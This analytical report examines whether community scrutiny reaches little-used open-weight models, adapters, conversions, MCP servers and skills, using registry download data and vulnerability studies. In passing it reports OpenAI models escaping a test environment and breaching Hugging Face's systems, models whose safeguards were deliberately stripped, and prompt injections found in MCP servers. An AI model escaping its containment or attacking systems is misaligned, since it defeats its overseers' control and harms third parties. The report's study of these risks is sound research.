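# Does community scrutiny reach little-used open models and agent tools?

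## The many-eyes argument and what it must show for small models and tools

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. People who publish such models, and the open tools that go with them, often defend the practice on safety grounds. They argue that if anyone can examine a model or tool, many people will, and together they will find its faults and get them fixed. Programmers first made this many-eyes argument about large open-source projects such as the Linux operating system, which had many expert users. Most of the models that people now upload to registries, the sites that host them for download, have hardly any users, so it is not obvious that the argument applies to them.

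### From a base model to a working agent

One AI agent on a laptop can depend on half a dozen separately published items. For example, Qwen, the model-building team of the Chinese company Alibaba, publishes Qwen3-8B-Base on Hugging Face, the main registry for open models. It is a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained as an assistant. Qwen also publishes Qwen3-8B, a fine-tune, which is an existing model trained further for a new task or style. A hobbyist might then make Qwen3-8B chat like a particular person by creating an adapter, a small add-on set of weights that changes a model's behavior. Somebody else might merge the adapter into the model and upload the result as a GGUF file. This is a conversion, a repackaged and usually compressed copy for running on an ordinary computer.

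Qwen makes GGUF conversions of its own models, and private individuals make conversions too. The registry's pages for both kinds of conversion include ready-made commands for connecting the model to an agent. On the page for *Agent_0.6b-Q8_0-GGUF*, a conversion by a user named u82, the commands install OpenClaw, an agent that carries out tasks on its user's machine. They also make the conversion OpenClaw's default model and include an option named "accept-risk".

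The agent then needs a way to act. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent access to a tool or data source through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. A sample configuration in Hugging Face's *Agent Libraries* connects a model to an MCP server that operates a web browser. It specifies the server's latest version, so a person who inspected last month's version may not have inspected the one that runs today. A skill is a package of instructions, often with code, that an agent loads for a kind of task. Nous Research offers its agent's users a skill for running GGUF models, with reference files on compression, server setup and troubleshooting.

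That chain is an illustration, but real ones that span several publishers are easy to find. For example, the Hugging Face user huginnfork offers compressed copies of Tess-4-27B, which another user, migtissera, fine-tuned from Qwen's Qwen3.6-27B. Here, "artifact" means any single published item in such a chain, whether a model, adapter, converted file, MCP server or skill, and "derivative" means a model made from another model.

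Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes a field in which the uploader of a derivative model may enter its base model. The site then labels the derivative as a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantized (compressed) version. Hugging Face also advises publishers to put GGUF versions in a separate repository. The advice is sensible for people with small computers, but it means that one model becomes several artifacts, each with its own page, and a careful study of one does not show up as a study of the others.

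### From Linux to the open letter of July 2026

The argument's slogan, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", comes from Eric Raymond's *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), an essay on how volunteers built Linux. Raymond named it Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, who started the project. In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, he states the law in full: if a project has a large enough base of testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly pin down almost every problem and somebody will see the fix.

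Raymond also explained why this should work. Each new user stresses the program and analyzes problems in a different way, which raises the odds that someone's approach will suit a given bug. People who hunt for bugs must talk to a coordinating developer but not much to each other, so many people can share the work with little coordination. Contributors also select themselves, and anyone who cares enough to use the software, learn how it works and attempt a repair probably has something useful to offer. Torvalds added a correction that matters a good deal for AI artifacts: the person who finds a problem is often not the person who understands and fixes it, and finding it is harder.

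Security specialists took up the idea, sometimes loosely. A paper that the software company Red Hat commissioned from the security firm TruSecure said that a program becomes safer when people can inspect the code, share it with experts, identify problems and create fixes quickly. Microsoft's *Linus's Law aka Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow* (2006) said the passage reads well but disputed its logic. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) traces the wider, long-standing consensus against "security by obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works, more to the field's collective experience than to records or peer review. Researchers have since tested Raymond's claim on software packages, however.

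Twenty years after its skeptical post, Microsoft took the opposite position. On 24 July 2026 it joined Nvidia, Meta, Hugging Face and others in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urges American policymakers not to restrict open models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with shepherding the letter, which grew from 25 signatories to 235 by 2 August. Microsoft's copy of the longer list includes GitHub and OpenClaw, so several of the organizations behind the registries and agents discussed here have endorsed the argument.

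The letter's signatories argue that open weights help safety because they "allow a broad community of researchers and developers to examine their behavior", find vulnerabilities, build safeguards and improve the models over time. They cite open-source software as a precedent that showed, in their view, that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. They say that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

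Academic versions of the claim are more specific about who examines the models. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "Scrutiny Channel" consisting of distributed red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), independent research into models' inner workings, and reproducible safety benchmarks, on a scale that no single company's safety team could match. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says more cautiously that open release widens the pool of people able to study a model and test it for vulnerabilities, which does not mean that they will.

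The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) extends the argument from models to the software around them. An agent's behavior depends heavily on its harness, the program that feeds the model context and carries out its actions. The foundation wants harnesses to be open, testable and auditable too, but adds that "openness alone does not guarantee trust".

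The signatories also argue that defenders need capable models they can run themselves. A good example is from July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, closed commercial models refused to analyze the attack logs, and Hugging Face turned to open models on its own machines. This is evidence that open models are useful in an emergency, but it doesn't show whether anyone has examined a given adapter or skill.

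### What the skeptics answer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days after the letter in *Our position on open-weights models*. He says the company has never sought a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he objects that guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply to open weights, and that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". He also disputes the letter's claim about safeguards, and thinks openness is at least as likely to make them harder to develop. He thinks tests before release should settle the matter for both open and closed models.

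The signatories take the spread of open models to mean that people can look for problems from more places, but Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, concludes that there are more places where someone would have to look. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, frequently across jurisdictions. A single participant can introduce a harmful behavior along the way, it becomes difficult to say who is accountable, and nobody can monitor the whole process from one place. Casper also says in a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, that it is hard to overstate how beneficial open models are for safety research.

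Both sides have money at stake. Axios notes that Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips, while Anthropic sells access to closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), published two days before the letter came out, reported that critics such as the White House adviser David Sacks suspect regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect incumbents in the name of safety. OpenAI signed the letter the weekend after it came out.

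Neither camp pays much attention to small artifacts. Amodei wants mandatory testing for "sufficiently capable" models and praises industry proposals that would exempt less capable ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, also covers only models near the frontier, to avoid burdening everyone else. Scott Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* for waiting, on the grounds that governments will act once misuse does visible damage. These positions are reasonable when the concern is bioweapons or mass hacking, but they leave community scrutiny as the main safeguard for a GGUF file with forty downloads, apart from any automatic checks its registry runs.

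### Five steps from openness to safety

For openness to make an artifact safer, several things have to happen in order. David Wheeler set out most of them for ordinary software in *Secure Programming for Linux and Unix HOWTO*: people must actually review the code, they must know what to look for, and fixes must come quickly and reach those who need them. With Torvalds's distinction between finding and fixing, the sequence for an AI artifact has five steps:

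1. Someone looks at the artifact.
2. The fault is visible to the person who looks.
3. That person reports it to somebody who can act.
4. The publisher or the registry fixes the artifact or removes it.
5. The people who already use it learn of the fault.

A failure at any step breaks the sequence, and AI artifacts differ from Linux at every step. A competent programmer can read source code, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, so reviewers mostly have to run the model on test inputs and watch what it does. A short trial can easily miss behavior that appears only in rare circumstances. An MCP server or a skill is closer to ordinary software, since a reviewer can read its code and instructions. Intent also matters. Raymond's bugs were accidents, and users found them because the program misbehaved. But a malicious upload, meaning an artifact published to harm its users, may work perfectly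 well at its advertised task.

Even experts can fail to report the flaws they find. Wheeler praises the developers of OpenBSD, a security-minded operating system, for their code reviews, but notes that they did not always tell the original authors about flaws, so a flaw could be fixed in one system and remain in another. Derivatives create more opportunities for this to happen. Tse and colleagues point out that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, whereas a fix to open weights works only if downstream developers choose to adopt it.

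Removal also requires agreement that there is a fault. Casper mentions about 7,000 models on Hugging Face found by searching for "uncensored" or "abliterated", labels for models whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards. These models are easy to find, but they stay up because many users want models without safeguards.

Whether community scrutiny catches a flaw also depends on where the flaw entered the lineage, the line of parent and child models from which a derivative descends. If the flaw was already in Qwen3-8B, the many people who study that model may catch it, and the obscure conversion benefits if the warning reaches its users. If the maker of the adapter introduced the flaw, studying the parent won't reveal it, so someone has to examine the adapter itself.

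### Permission to look, and looking

People use "openness" to claim both that anyone may inspect each artifact and that someone does. The first claim is true of open artifacts more or less by definition. Supporters often prove the first claim and then draw conclusions that require the second.

Wheeler listed conditions under which people stop reviewing code, the first being that the product is niche or rarely used. Datamation's *The Myth of Open Source Security*, by the programmer John Viega, explains that people read source code mostly for their own benefit, either to adapt a program or because their employer requires an audit. Viega's example was the mailing-list program Mailman, whose users each assumed that somebody else had checked it, when nobody had. At a 2025 meeting on government software supply chains, summarized in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), a participant made a similar point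 about open source in general, saying that a project's other developers review each change in theory, but no one is really looking in practice.

A simple calculation shows how steeply scrutiny can fall with use. Suppose each user has the same small, independent chance *p* of noticing and reporting a fault. The chance that at least one of *n* users does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a thousand, 10,000 users will almost certainly catch the fault, while 200 users have about an 18% chance. The real figures are unknown, and independence is a generous assumption, since Mailman's users were all relying on each other. But the formula is a fair rendering of Raymond's reasoning, and it predicts that openness will work very well for a popular model but do little for an obscure one.

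So it matters how one counts. Coverage, the share that has received a stated kind of check, has two natural measures:

- coverage by artifact is the number of artifacts checked, divided by the number of artifacts in the registry;
- coverage by download is the number of downloads that went to checked artifacts, divided by all downloads.

Coverage measured by downloads can differ greatly from coverage measured by repositories. theCUBE Research reports that 1.5% of public model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, so a team that examined exactly those repositories would cover 99.2% of downloads but only 1.5% of repositories. The download figure is the better guide to what a typical download exposes its user to. The repository figure is more relevant to how much room there is to hide something, and to the situation of someone who needs a model for an unusual language or trade and finds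 only one, which nobody has checked. Both figures are valid, but using one to answer a question about the other is a mistake.

Human scrutiny and automatic scanning need separate counts. A scanner, a program that checks artifacts for unsafe or malicious content, can process every upload, so coverage by artifact may approach 100% even if no person has opened a file. Scanning is useful, but the mechanism Raymond described depends on reviewers who differ from each other. A scanner applies the same tests to every file, so it misses the same kinds of fault in all of them.

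### The comparison with closed systems

A poor record for small open models and tools would not by itself count in favor of closed ones. *Review by many eyes does not always prevent buggy code* argues that, in ordinary software, there are now far too many open projects to assume that any one has been reviewed, and too few people qualified to review security code. But it adds that even fewer people look at proprietary code, and that they are subject to groupthink and pressure from managers.

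A hobbyist's adapter should be compared with a customized closed model, such as one that a company has fine-tuned through a vendor's paid service for its own staff or customers. Comparing it with a large closed laboratory's flagship model would be unfair, because millions of people use the flagship and many outside researchers probe it. Similarly, an open MCP server or skill should be compared with a closed plug-in. Outsiders cannot inspect the internals of the customized model or the plug-in, and often cannot even try the customized model. The vendor's control does not guarantee that safeguards survive customization either, since Casper and colleagues note that several demonstrations of harmful fine-tuning used vendors' own fine-tuning services.

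The advantage of closed systems comes later in the sequence, in fixing problems and notifying users. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluation found the new one excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm. OpenAI could not do that with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which Casper and colleagues put at over 3 million downloads a month. Participants at the 2025 supply-chain meeting also described a trade-off in which buyers of proprietary software know the company but cannot see what the program does, while users of open source can see the work but may not know the people behind it.

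Wheeler recounts a case in which a back door went unreported for years while the source code was closed. Between 1992 and 1994, the software company Borland deliberately put a back door into its database server InterBase, where it stayed for at least six years. Borland released the source code in July 2000, a volunteer project called Firebird began to work with it, and by December the volunteers had found the back door. Wheeler adds that anyone could have found it earlier by listing the readable text in the finished program, a routine technique among attackers, so secrecy had mostly kept out the people who would have reported it. In 2000, outsiders gained both access to the code and a reason to read it, because they meant to build on it. A little-used adapter on Hugging Face offers access, but if no one wants to build on it, it has had no outside scrutiny, like a company's private fine-tune,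 although a suspicious user can still open the adapter and test it.

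## How downloads and attention are spread

Most models on Hugging Face have few users. In August 2026 the company published a review of activity on its registry since January. Over that period, the number of public model repositories grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a short news summary of the review, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. The summary also gives the figure quoted earlier from theCUBE Research, that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads.

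The top 1.5% is about 44,000 repositories. The other 2.9 million share the remaining 0.8% of downloads, so an average repository in the top group has roughly 8,000 times as many downloads as an average one outside it. About 380,000 of these 2.9 million have at least 200 downloads. The registry also gained about 2,500 models a day over the period, which suggests that looking at each one would take many people.

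Downloads are also concentrated within the popular group. In *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman added up the previous 30 days of downloads for the 3,000 most-downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The top ten models had 24.8% of the total, the top 100 had 53.4% and the top 1,000 had 89.2%. This gives the many-eyes argument some support, since reviewers who examined only the top 100 models would cover more than half of the downloads in the sample.

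### Two measures of concentration

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied downloads more carefully, using Hugging Face's own weekly records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The 851,000 models that remained, out of 1.88 million then on the site, accounted for 97.6% of downloads. For the 2,875 models that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one of 265 weeks, they paid trained annotators to record details such as size, training methods and parent model.

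To track concentration they used two measures from economics. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of everyone's market shares. On the scale they used, a monopoly scores 1, ten equal competitors score 0.1, and a market of very many small competitors scores close to 0. The Gini coefficient measures inequality across the whole distribution, from 0 when every model has the same number of downloads to almost 1 when a single model has them all. To calculate it, one takes the average difference in downloads between two models picked at random and divides it by twice the average number of downloads per model:

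*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

Here *x*ᵢ is the number of downloads of model *i*, *n* is the number of models and *x̄* is their average.

The two measures differ sharply on how concentrated Hugging Face downloads are. The August 2026 figures imply a Gini coefficient of at least 0.977 (0.992 minus 0.015). The true value must be higher, because this calculation assumes equal downloads within the top 1.5% and within the rest. But the shares that Friedman reports for the top 3,000 models imply a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of only 0.01 to 0.02, because even the leading model has just 9.1% of the sample's downloads. An index that low would ease concerns about monopoly but not about scrutiny, because it squares each share, so 2.9 million little-used repositories add almost nothing to it.

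Longpre and colleagues found that concentration fell after 2022, when thousands of hobbyists began adapting the image generator Stable Diffusion, and started to rise again in 2025 with the success of DeepSeek and Qwen. Their 200-download cutoff suits a study of market power, but it excludes the million models that matter most for this report. Together, those models had 2.4% of downloads, an average of about 50 each.

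### From "approximately half" to 85.6%

Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that "approximately half" of models had fewer than 200 downloads. That fits the records of Longpre and colleagues but is hard to reconcile with the August figure.

| | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models on Hugging Face | 1.88 million | 2.96 million |
| Models with at least 200 downloads | 851,000 | about 426,000 |
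| Share with fewer than 200 | 55% | 85.6% |

Growth in the number of models cannot explain the change. Even if all 1.08 million added models had fewer than 200 downloads, the share below 200 would have reached only 71%. The number of models with at least 200 downloads seems to have halved, which should not happen with lifetime totals unless publishers deleted several hundred thousand fairly popular models or Hugging Face changed how it counts downloads. The difference in method makes the drop harder to explain, because counting each user only once a day should make it harder for a model to reach 200.

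A fault in the counter may be one factor. In a forum thread of June 2026, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user who recorded the totals daily showed that they were falling. Qwen3.5-4B went from 19.7 million lifetime downloads to 18.0 million in five days, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 10.4%. A Hugging Face employee replied that this was a known issue. But a 10% loss would push only models just above 200 downloads below that number. Only a much larger correction could explain the gap, and nobody has shown that there was one, so the difference is still unexplained. On either figure, more than a million models have fewer than 200 downloads.

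Hugging Face's spring report attributes 49.6% of all downloads to the 200 most-downloaded models. Longpre and colleagues report the same percentage, but for the 2,875 models that reached a weekly top 200 at some point in five years. Anyone planning a review of the most popular models would want to know which count is right, because the second group is about fourteen times as large.

### Likes and downloads

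The models that Hugging Face users "like" on the site are mostly different from the ones that programs download. Only one repository was in both the top 25 by likes and the top 25 by downloads in the August review. No model published in 2026 was in the top 25 by downloads, and thirteen of the 25 dated from 2022. The AI Wire gives the example of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. It had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months but only 5,156 likes. By contrast, Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, got more than 13,000 likes in its first month, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on Hugging Face's fall report.

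Downloads and likes measure scrutiny only indirectly. An application that fetches all-MiniLM-L6-v2 every time it restarts can add thousands of downloads without anyone looking at the model. A like usually means that someone has seen the model's page, but it doesn't show that they ran or tested the model. Some of the most-downloaded models may therefore have had less human attention than their rank suggests, though many developers depend on them and would notice if they broke.

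Attention is also brief. Hugging Face notes in the spring report that engagement with an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. If a fault takes longer than that to appear, or the publisher introduces it in a later update, most of the people who might have caught it are no longer engaging with the model.

### Derivatives and conversions

The number of derivatives is growing quickly, and Qwen has the most. Constellation Research quotes the August review as counting 151,448 models based on Qwen and 82,506 based on Google's models. According to 凤凰网, 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day, and there were more than 170,000 by the end of November.

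These totals depend on what counts as a derivative. The spring report gives more than 113,000 models built on Qwen, or more than 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag is included. Alibaba claims over 300,000, about twice Hugging Face's August count, as TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* points out. Some of the additional models may be on ModelScope, Alibaba's own registry.

The most important figure for the many-eyes argument is that Qwen had published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models on Hugging Face by August, or about one in 530, while other people and organizations made the rest. The number of repositories that declare the GGUF format grew by 464% in seven months, compared with 16% for those that declare Transformers, the most widely used software library for running models.

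Some third-party conversions are widely used. Longpre and colleagues found that three organizations that mainly repackage other developers' models, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, had over 22% of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, counting only models less than a year old. Carefully checking those three accounts would protect many users. But tens of thousands of other conversions could still have hardly any users, and the Qwen total does not show how downloads are divided among conversions.

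The distribution of downloads is less clear for adapters, because Hugging Face's headline percentages count them together with other model repositories. The nearest figure comes from Longpre and colleagues, who found that models made with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that produces most adapters, had 8.8% of downloads in 2025. That figure covers only the 2,875 popular models that annotators examined, so it leaves out little-used adapters. People publish skills and MCP servers mostly through other registries, which Hugging Face's percentages don't cover. Downloads from a registry of small tools might have a similar distribution, but we can't infer that from data on models.

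### What a download count records

According to *Models Download Stats*, Hugging Face counts every GET or HEAD request for certain files as a download. A GET request fetches a file, but a HEAD request only asks for information about it, so a program can add to the count without fetching anything. The counted file is usually config.json, a small settings file, but the rules vary by software library. According to a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, every model file in a GGUF repository counts separately. A person who tries four compressed versions of one model therefore adds four downloads.

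Repeat and automated requests greatly inflate download totals. For example, vLLM, a program for serving models, automatically downloads an old Meta model called OPT-125M during its own software tests, and hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. To limit this effect, Longpre and colleagues counted only downloads of models less than a year old in some of their analyses. Their basic rule was to count one download per user per day, which gave 2.2 billion downloads over five years for 851,000 models. Friedman used the public counter and recorded 2.81 billion in 30 days for 3,000 models. Use of the registry grew in between, but repeat requests probably explain a large part of the gap.

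Download counts can also be too low, so an adapter that shows zero downloads may still have users. In *Downloads not being tracked*, another forum thread, a person who had published several adapters complained that only some showed downloads. Adding a config.json file solved part of the problem, but the count still seemed to leave out people who downloaded only the weights.

Hugging Face cannot see what happens to a file after it is downloaded. A company may download a model once, copy it to a hundred machines and use it to answer millions of requests. The download count also excludes people who use a model through an online service or get it from ModelScope or another mirror. Publishers on Hugging Face's Enterprise Plus plan can buy detailed request records, but only for their own repositories, so an outsider cannot tell whether 150 downloads came from 150 people or from one person's nightly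 script.

Automated traffic is concentrated on old, popular models, so public counts probably understate little-used models' share of human users. In the records of Longpre and colleagues, the least-downloaded 55% of models had 2.4% of downloads. In Hugging Face's August review, the least-downloaded 98.5% had 0.8%. The two snapshots are a year apart, and the unexplained change in the counts may affect the comparison, but the difference is consistent with machines accounting for much of the traffic to the most popular models. The ratio of 8,000 to one therefore describes server requests fairly but probably exaggerates the gap in human use.

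### If hardly anyone uses them, does it matter?

Defenders of open release can accept all of this and still argue that leaving little-used models unexamined does little harm, because most models that nobody reads about aren't run by anyone either. That argument works well for the typical download. If 99.2% of downloads go to 44,000 repositories, an hour of work on those repositories protects far more people than an hour spent on the rest.

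The long tail's total exposure is still not trivial. If its 0.8% share of downloads held for the month Friedman sampled, the 2.9 million less popular repositories had at least 22 million downloads in 30 days. Many of those were repeats or automated requests, but the tail probably accounts for more than 0.8% of human use, so millions of real uses a month is a reasonable guess.

Whether little-used models expose more people to faults than popular ones depends on how often users report faults. Suppose again that each user has a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing and reporting a fault, and that the registry removes a faulty model at the first report. A faulty popular model then reaches about 1,000 users on average before the registry removes it. A faulty model with 50 users has a 95% chance of never being reported, so it reaches nearly all of them on average. Each fault in an obscure model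 therefore does much less harm than one in a popular model. But about 2.5 million models have fewer than 200 downloads. If they average 50 users each, and if faults are as common among them as among the top 44,000, the obscure models expose nearly three times as many people in total.

The result reverses if the reporting rate is one in 10,000. Each fault in a popular model then reaches up to 10,000 people, and popular models could expose three and a half times as many people as obscure ones. The two groups expose equal numbers at a rate of roughly one in 3,000. Nobody knows the real rate, and the assumption that faults are equally common in both groups may be wrong, but the calculation shows a tension in the defenders' position. The long tail matters least when users seldom report faults, but in that case community scrutiny does little for popular models either. If users report faults readily,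 popular models get safer quickly and most of the remaining exposure is in the tail.

Download totals also give a student's experiment the same weight as a hospital's decision to put a model into service. Hugging Face observes that communities around particular languages and specialties often keep using their models even when overall download counts are modest. Someone who publishes a malicious upload to target one company needs only one download, so a low count is poor evidence that such an upload did no damage. Download records cannot show how common this targeting is.

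A little-used artifact may also become popular suddenly. No 2026 model is in the top 25 by downloads, which suggests that reaching the very top takes time, but a rise from 50 users to 50,000 would matter more here. Registry totals are snapshots and do not show how often that happens. When it does, reviewers arrive only with the new users, so if one user in a thousand reports a fault, about 1,000 people would already have used a faulty artifact by the time of the first report.

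AI agents could make such rises faster. Hugging Face has begun to record the coding agents that call its registry directly, and their shares of this traffic vary widely. Anthropic's Claude Code had 67.8% in April 2026, 6.4% in May and 44.4% in July. If the makers of a popular agent changed the model it fetches by default, a little-known repository could gain many downloads within weeks, and few of the people running the agent would have reason to open the model's page.

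## Whether popular packages and tools have fewer flaws

If the many-eyes argument is right, popular software should contain fewer flaws than obscure software. Researchers have tested versions of this idea on ordinary software since at least 2009 and on MCP servers since 2025. Most of the results appear to count against it, but the studies of ordinary software mostly counted reported flaws, and popular software could have more of those even if it had fewer flaws in total.

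### Reported flaws in ordinary packages

The "popularity hypothesis" is the idea that a program's popularity affects its security. Ruohonen and Ramadan (2025), in *The Popularity Hypothesis in Software Security*, tested it on 381,993 packages written in PHP, a programming language for websites. Their data included six measures of each package's popularity, among them installs, stars on the code-hosting site GitHub (a kind of public bookmark) and the number of other packages that depend on it. The data also included the number of versions released and the number of reported vulnerabilities, meaning flaws an attacker could exploit.

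Only 777 packages, about 0.2%, had any reported vulnerability. More than half had one, while 93 had nine or more. The 777 were more popular on average than the rest by every measure, so Ruohonen and Ramadan conclude that the hypothesis holds for PHP and that popular packages have the worse record of reported vulnerabilities.

Popularity still doesn't help much in predicting which packages have a reported vulnerability. Ruohonen and Ramadan trained three kinds of classifiers, which are programs that learn to sort items into groups. They scored them partly by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of vulnerable packages identified and the share of other packages correctly cleared. Random guessing scores 0.5. The best classifier scored 0.84 with all the measures, but one that used only the number of releases scored 0.79. If a classifier were right about 84% of each group, it would flag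 around 61,600 packages in the whole collection, and only about 650 of them would have a reported vulnerability.

A 2018 study of Java packages by Siavvas and colleagues concluded that popularity is not a reliable indicator of security. Ruohonen and Ramadan say they failed to replicate this conclusion, but the two results are compatible. With nearly 400,000 packages, even a weak association shows up clearly in the averages, though it can still be a poor guide to any single package.

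Work on Linux software is consistent with the PHP study. *M-STAR* (2018) covers Debian, a Linux-based operating system with 2,339 reported vulnerabilities in 2015 and 2016. Two web browsers, Chromium (297) and Firefox (153), accounted for nearly a fifth of them.

Meneely and Williams tested Linus's Law more directly in 2009. According to Millar's *Vulnerability Detection in Open Source Software* (2022), they found that files changed by nine or more developers were sixteen times as likely to have a vulnerability as files changed by fewer. This seems to count against the idea that adding developers makes code safer, but people who change a file are not necessarily reviewing it. A file that many people need to change is probably central and complicated, and each fix can add another developer to the count.

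### Why reported flaws don't measure actual flaws

Popular software may have more reported flaws because more people examine it, because it is larger, or because attackers target it. All three explanations probably apply to Chromium and Firefox, which are very large, have very many users, and constantly handle data from unvetted websites.

A simple formula separates the number of flaws from the chance of finding them. If a package has had *N* flaws over its history, and people find and report each one with probability *q*, the expected number of reported flaws is

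*R* = *N* × *q*

Raymond argues that popularity raises *q*. Suppose that two packages each start with 40 flaws. Users of the popular one report 30, and its developers fix them all, so it has 30 flaws on record and 10 left in the code. Nobody examines the obscure one, so it has none on record and all 40 left. A study that counted reported flaws would rank the obscure package as safer, even though scrutiny worked as Raymond described.

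Ruohonen and Ramadan found that 99.8% of PHP packages had no reported vulnerability, but they doubt that many people would believe these 381,216 packages are all free of flaws. They suggest that Linus's Law may help explain their result, since developers are more likely to review a popular package. Millar cites an estimate of 5 to 10 vulnerabilities per 10,000 lines of code in custom Java applications. Software libraries average between 10,000 and 200,000 lines, so at that rate a library would contain 5 to 200 vulnerabilities. A library with none on record has probably never been properly examined.

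Size affects *N* directly, since a project with ten times as much code, written with the same care, has about ten times as many flaws. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) adds that small projects are easier to audit, while very large ones often include a lot of other people's code.

*Increased security through open source* (Hoepman and Jacobs, 2008) uses "security" for the number and severity of a system's flaws, "exposure" for the likelihood of a successful attack, and "risk" for exposure combined with the damage an attack would do. A prominent target has higher exposure even if its code is no worse than other systems' code. Attacks also reveal flaws, which makes the target's record look worse.

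Hoepman and Jacobs argue that publishing an existing program's code adds no flaws and, although it increases exposure for a while, improves security in the long run, partly because developers take more care over code that everyone can see. They cite evidence that open-source projects release patches almost twice as fast as closed ones. But they acknowledge the objection that attackers will almost certainly read the code even if no qualified reviewer does.

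Lists of reported flaws don't show how much reviewing goes on. One participant in the 2025 government supply-chain meeting said that no one really reviews open-source code, in effect claiming that *q* is low even for projects with many developers. According to *S3C2 Summit 2025-07*, the participant concluded that someone has to check either who is contributing or what they contribute. This was the impression of one of the 12 officials at the meeting, not a measurement, but that official's agency has to decide what software to trust.

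### Known flaws in MCP servers

There are very few public records of flaws in MCP servers. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) analyzes a curated set of 24 validated vulnerabilities, 14 of which have the highest severity rating. *Exposed by Design* (2026) fully tested 414 servers on the public internet and obtained entries in GitHub's advisory system for 68 vulnerabilities, so a single team testing servers can evidently find more flaws than a careful search of existing reports.

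Researchers also tend to look at servers with many stars. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) selected 100 projects from GitHub search results ranked by stars. It then searched those projects' security notices and a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. But most MCP artifacts have fewer than ten stars, according to earlier work described in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026). An obscure server may have no known flaws only because no researcher has examined it.

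One way around this is to apply the same audit to every server, popular or not, so that the chance of detecting a flaw doesn't depend on how many people have looked. Such an audit also examines the current code, so it counts the flaws that remain after any community review and repair, which are the ones that matter to users.

### TrendAI's audit of 9,695 servers

TrendAI, a company that sells security products, published the largest study of this kind to compare servers by popularity, *Stars Don't Save You*. Between November 2025 and March 2026, its researchers collected data from GitHub and three MCP directories, Glama, Lobehub and PulseMCP, including each server's stars and commits (saved changes to the code). They matched this data with the results of an earlier AI-run audit of the servers' source code, which gave them both kinds of information for 9,695 servers.

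The audit had flagged 5,832 of these. The researchers set aside 3,573 whose only problem was a lack of authentication, meaning the server doesn't check who is using it. That left 2,259 servers, or 23% of the total, with 4,982 issues between them. Missing authentication was still the most common issue, with 2,054 cases, because the researchers counted it on servers that also had other problems. They also counted 880 cases of access to files that should be off limits, 490 ways to make a server stop working and 476 ways to run unauthorized commands.

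Another 185 issues were prompt injections, text that could manipulate the agent using the server. TrendAI classes these as malicious behavior, but the author's intent is rarely clear from the code alone. An AI audit by VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files for malware, flagged nearly 8% of MCP servers on GitHub as potentially malicious, but VirusTotal also said that people can publish dangerously flawed code without bad intentions.

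TrendAI grouped servers in three ways and compared the average number of issues per server:

| Grouping | Tiers | Average number of issues |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub stars | 50 or more; 10–49; 1–9; none | Little change between tiers |
| Commits | 100 or more; 50–99; 10–49; 1–9; none | Little change, except that servers with no commits had the highest average |
| Verification badge | Verified; unverified | No significant difference |

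The servers with no commits are probably mostly copies of other projects, and TrendAI attributes their issues to the originals. The badge result is less surprising than it sounds, because directories use badges for different things. Some inspect the code, while others confirm who owns a server or consider its stars and visitors. The three specialist directories also each listed only 512 to 844 of the servers.

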